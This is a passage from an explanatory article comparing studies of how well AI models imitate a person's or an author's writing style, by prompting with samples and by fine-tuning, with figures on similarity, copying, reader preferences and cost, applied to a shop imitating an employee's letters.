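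Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. For every model except Gemini, the average imitation was further from the samples than a typical review by another customer.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples. A comparison of each reviewer's own two sets of reviews found only 58 identical sentences. In one review, Gemini reused a customer's joke about a brand almost word for word and changed the brand. A longer prompt with detailed style advice and a strict ban on copying reduced the number of identical sentences only to 690, and it did little to improve the other models' imitations.

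Most of the other models had the opposite problem and generally repeated a reviewer's favourite phrases less from one review to the next than the reviewer did. A ban on copying may therefore remove part of the reviewer's voice along with the plagiarism. Consistent reviewers were easier to imitate, and the effect was significant for five of the six models, but having a distinctive style made no reliable difference. A shop that writes consistently may therefore get better results than one whose style is quirky but changeable.

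*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) reports much better imitations. It used data from an earlier study in which 81 people each wrote two short texts without help and edited four drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini to sound like themselves. The tasks included thank-you letters, condolences and apologies. Maier and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one of each person's unaided texts as a sample, had them write the same four pieces that the person had edited, and compared the results with the person's other unaided text.

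| Text | Average similarity to the person's other text |
|---|---|
| o4-mini's draft | 0.498 |
| The draft after the person edited it | 0.546 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with one sample | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 with one sample | 0.649 |
| The person's own unaided text | 0.701 |

They express the improvement as the share of the gap that each method closes:

share closed = (similarity − 0.498) / (0.701 − 0.498).

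This gives about 71 per cent for Claude, 74 for GPT-5.5 and 24 for people editing a draft. The comparison slightly favours the newer models because the o4-mini drafts came from an older model with no sample. Nobody tested GPT-5.5 or Claude without a sample, so some of the gain may come from better writing in general. A classifier could still separate both models' texts from people's with high accuracy, although for GPT-5.5 it relied mostly on length.

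The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They used the same embedding model, and a similarity of 0.701 is a distance of 0.299. An average pair of texts by one person in Maier's data would therefore fail Gupta and Ishihara's test. Short personal letters seem to provide less information for the embedding than long reviews, so the numbers for one kind of text don't apply to the other. Newer models may well get much closer to a person's style and still rarely pass for that person. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026 or asked people who knew the writers to judge the texts.

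The shop owner could set aside twenty of Jo's old replies, have the model answer the same complaints using Jo's other letters as samples, and ask a regular customer to pick Jo's letter from each pair. If the customer is right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing, that would be a good sign, provided the owner also checks that the model didn't copy sentences from the samples.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

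Fine-tuning on an author's work puts the style into the model's weights. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting by having models compete against 28 writers from leading creative writing programmes. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

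The writers and the prompted models received the same brief, with 20 excerpts by the author they had to imitate, a description of the author's style and details of what to write about. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each produced a third of the prompted texts. For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works, leaving out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

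The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human text and an AI text without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, readers also saw the author's original passage. The study reports odds ratios, which can make the preferences look larger than they are. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned models corresponds to readers choosing the AI text 74 per cent of the time. This table gives the approximate shares. Those for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios.

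| Readers and question | Chose the prompted AI | Chose the fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preferences and made the texts much harder to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted texts as AI and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits such as clichés, which had put the trained writers off. A prompt only adds evidence about the author, whereas fine-tuning changes the assistant's trained default.

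The comparison is somewhat uneven. The prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. The fine-tuned model had also trained on whole careers' worth of writing, while the prompts contained only 20 excerpts. All three models date from 2024, so the gap might be smaller with newer models if they imitate better from a sample.

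In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) describe the same contest with 131 general readers. They report that the experts preferred the human text in 82.7 per cent of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI text in 62 per cent after fine-tuning. These figures are more lopsided than the table's shares for writing quality, perhaps because they are based on the majority choice of the three experts who judged each pair.

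The general readers mostly gave flow, organisation and clarity as their reasons, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. A gift shop's customers are probably more like the general readers, who found that the prompted models matched the author's style as closely as the human writers did.

Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, including generating the text, and results were no better for authors with more published work. Amount of text may still matter for much smaller collections. The lowest cost for any author was $25, which at the study's prices implies nearly a million tokens of training, while three hundred of Jo's letters, at sixty words each, come to only 18,000 words.
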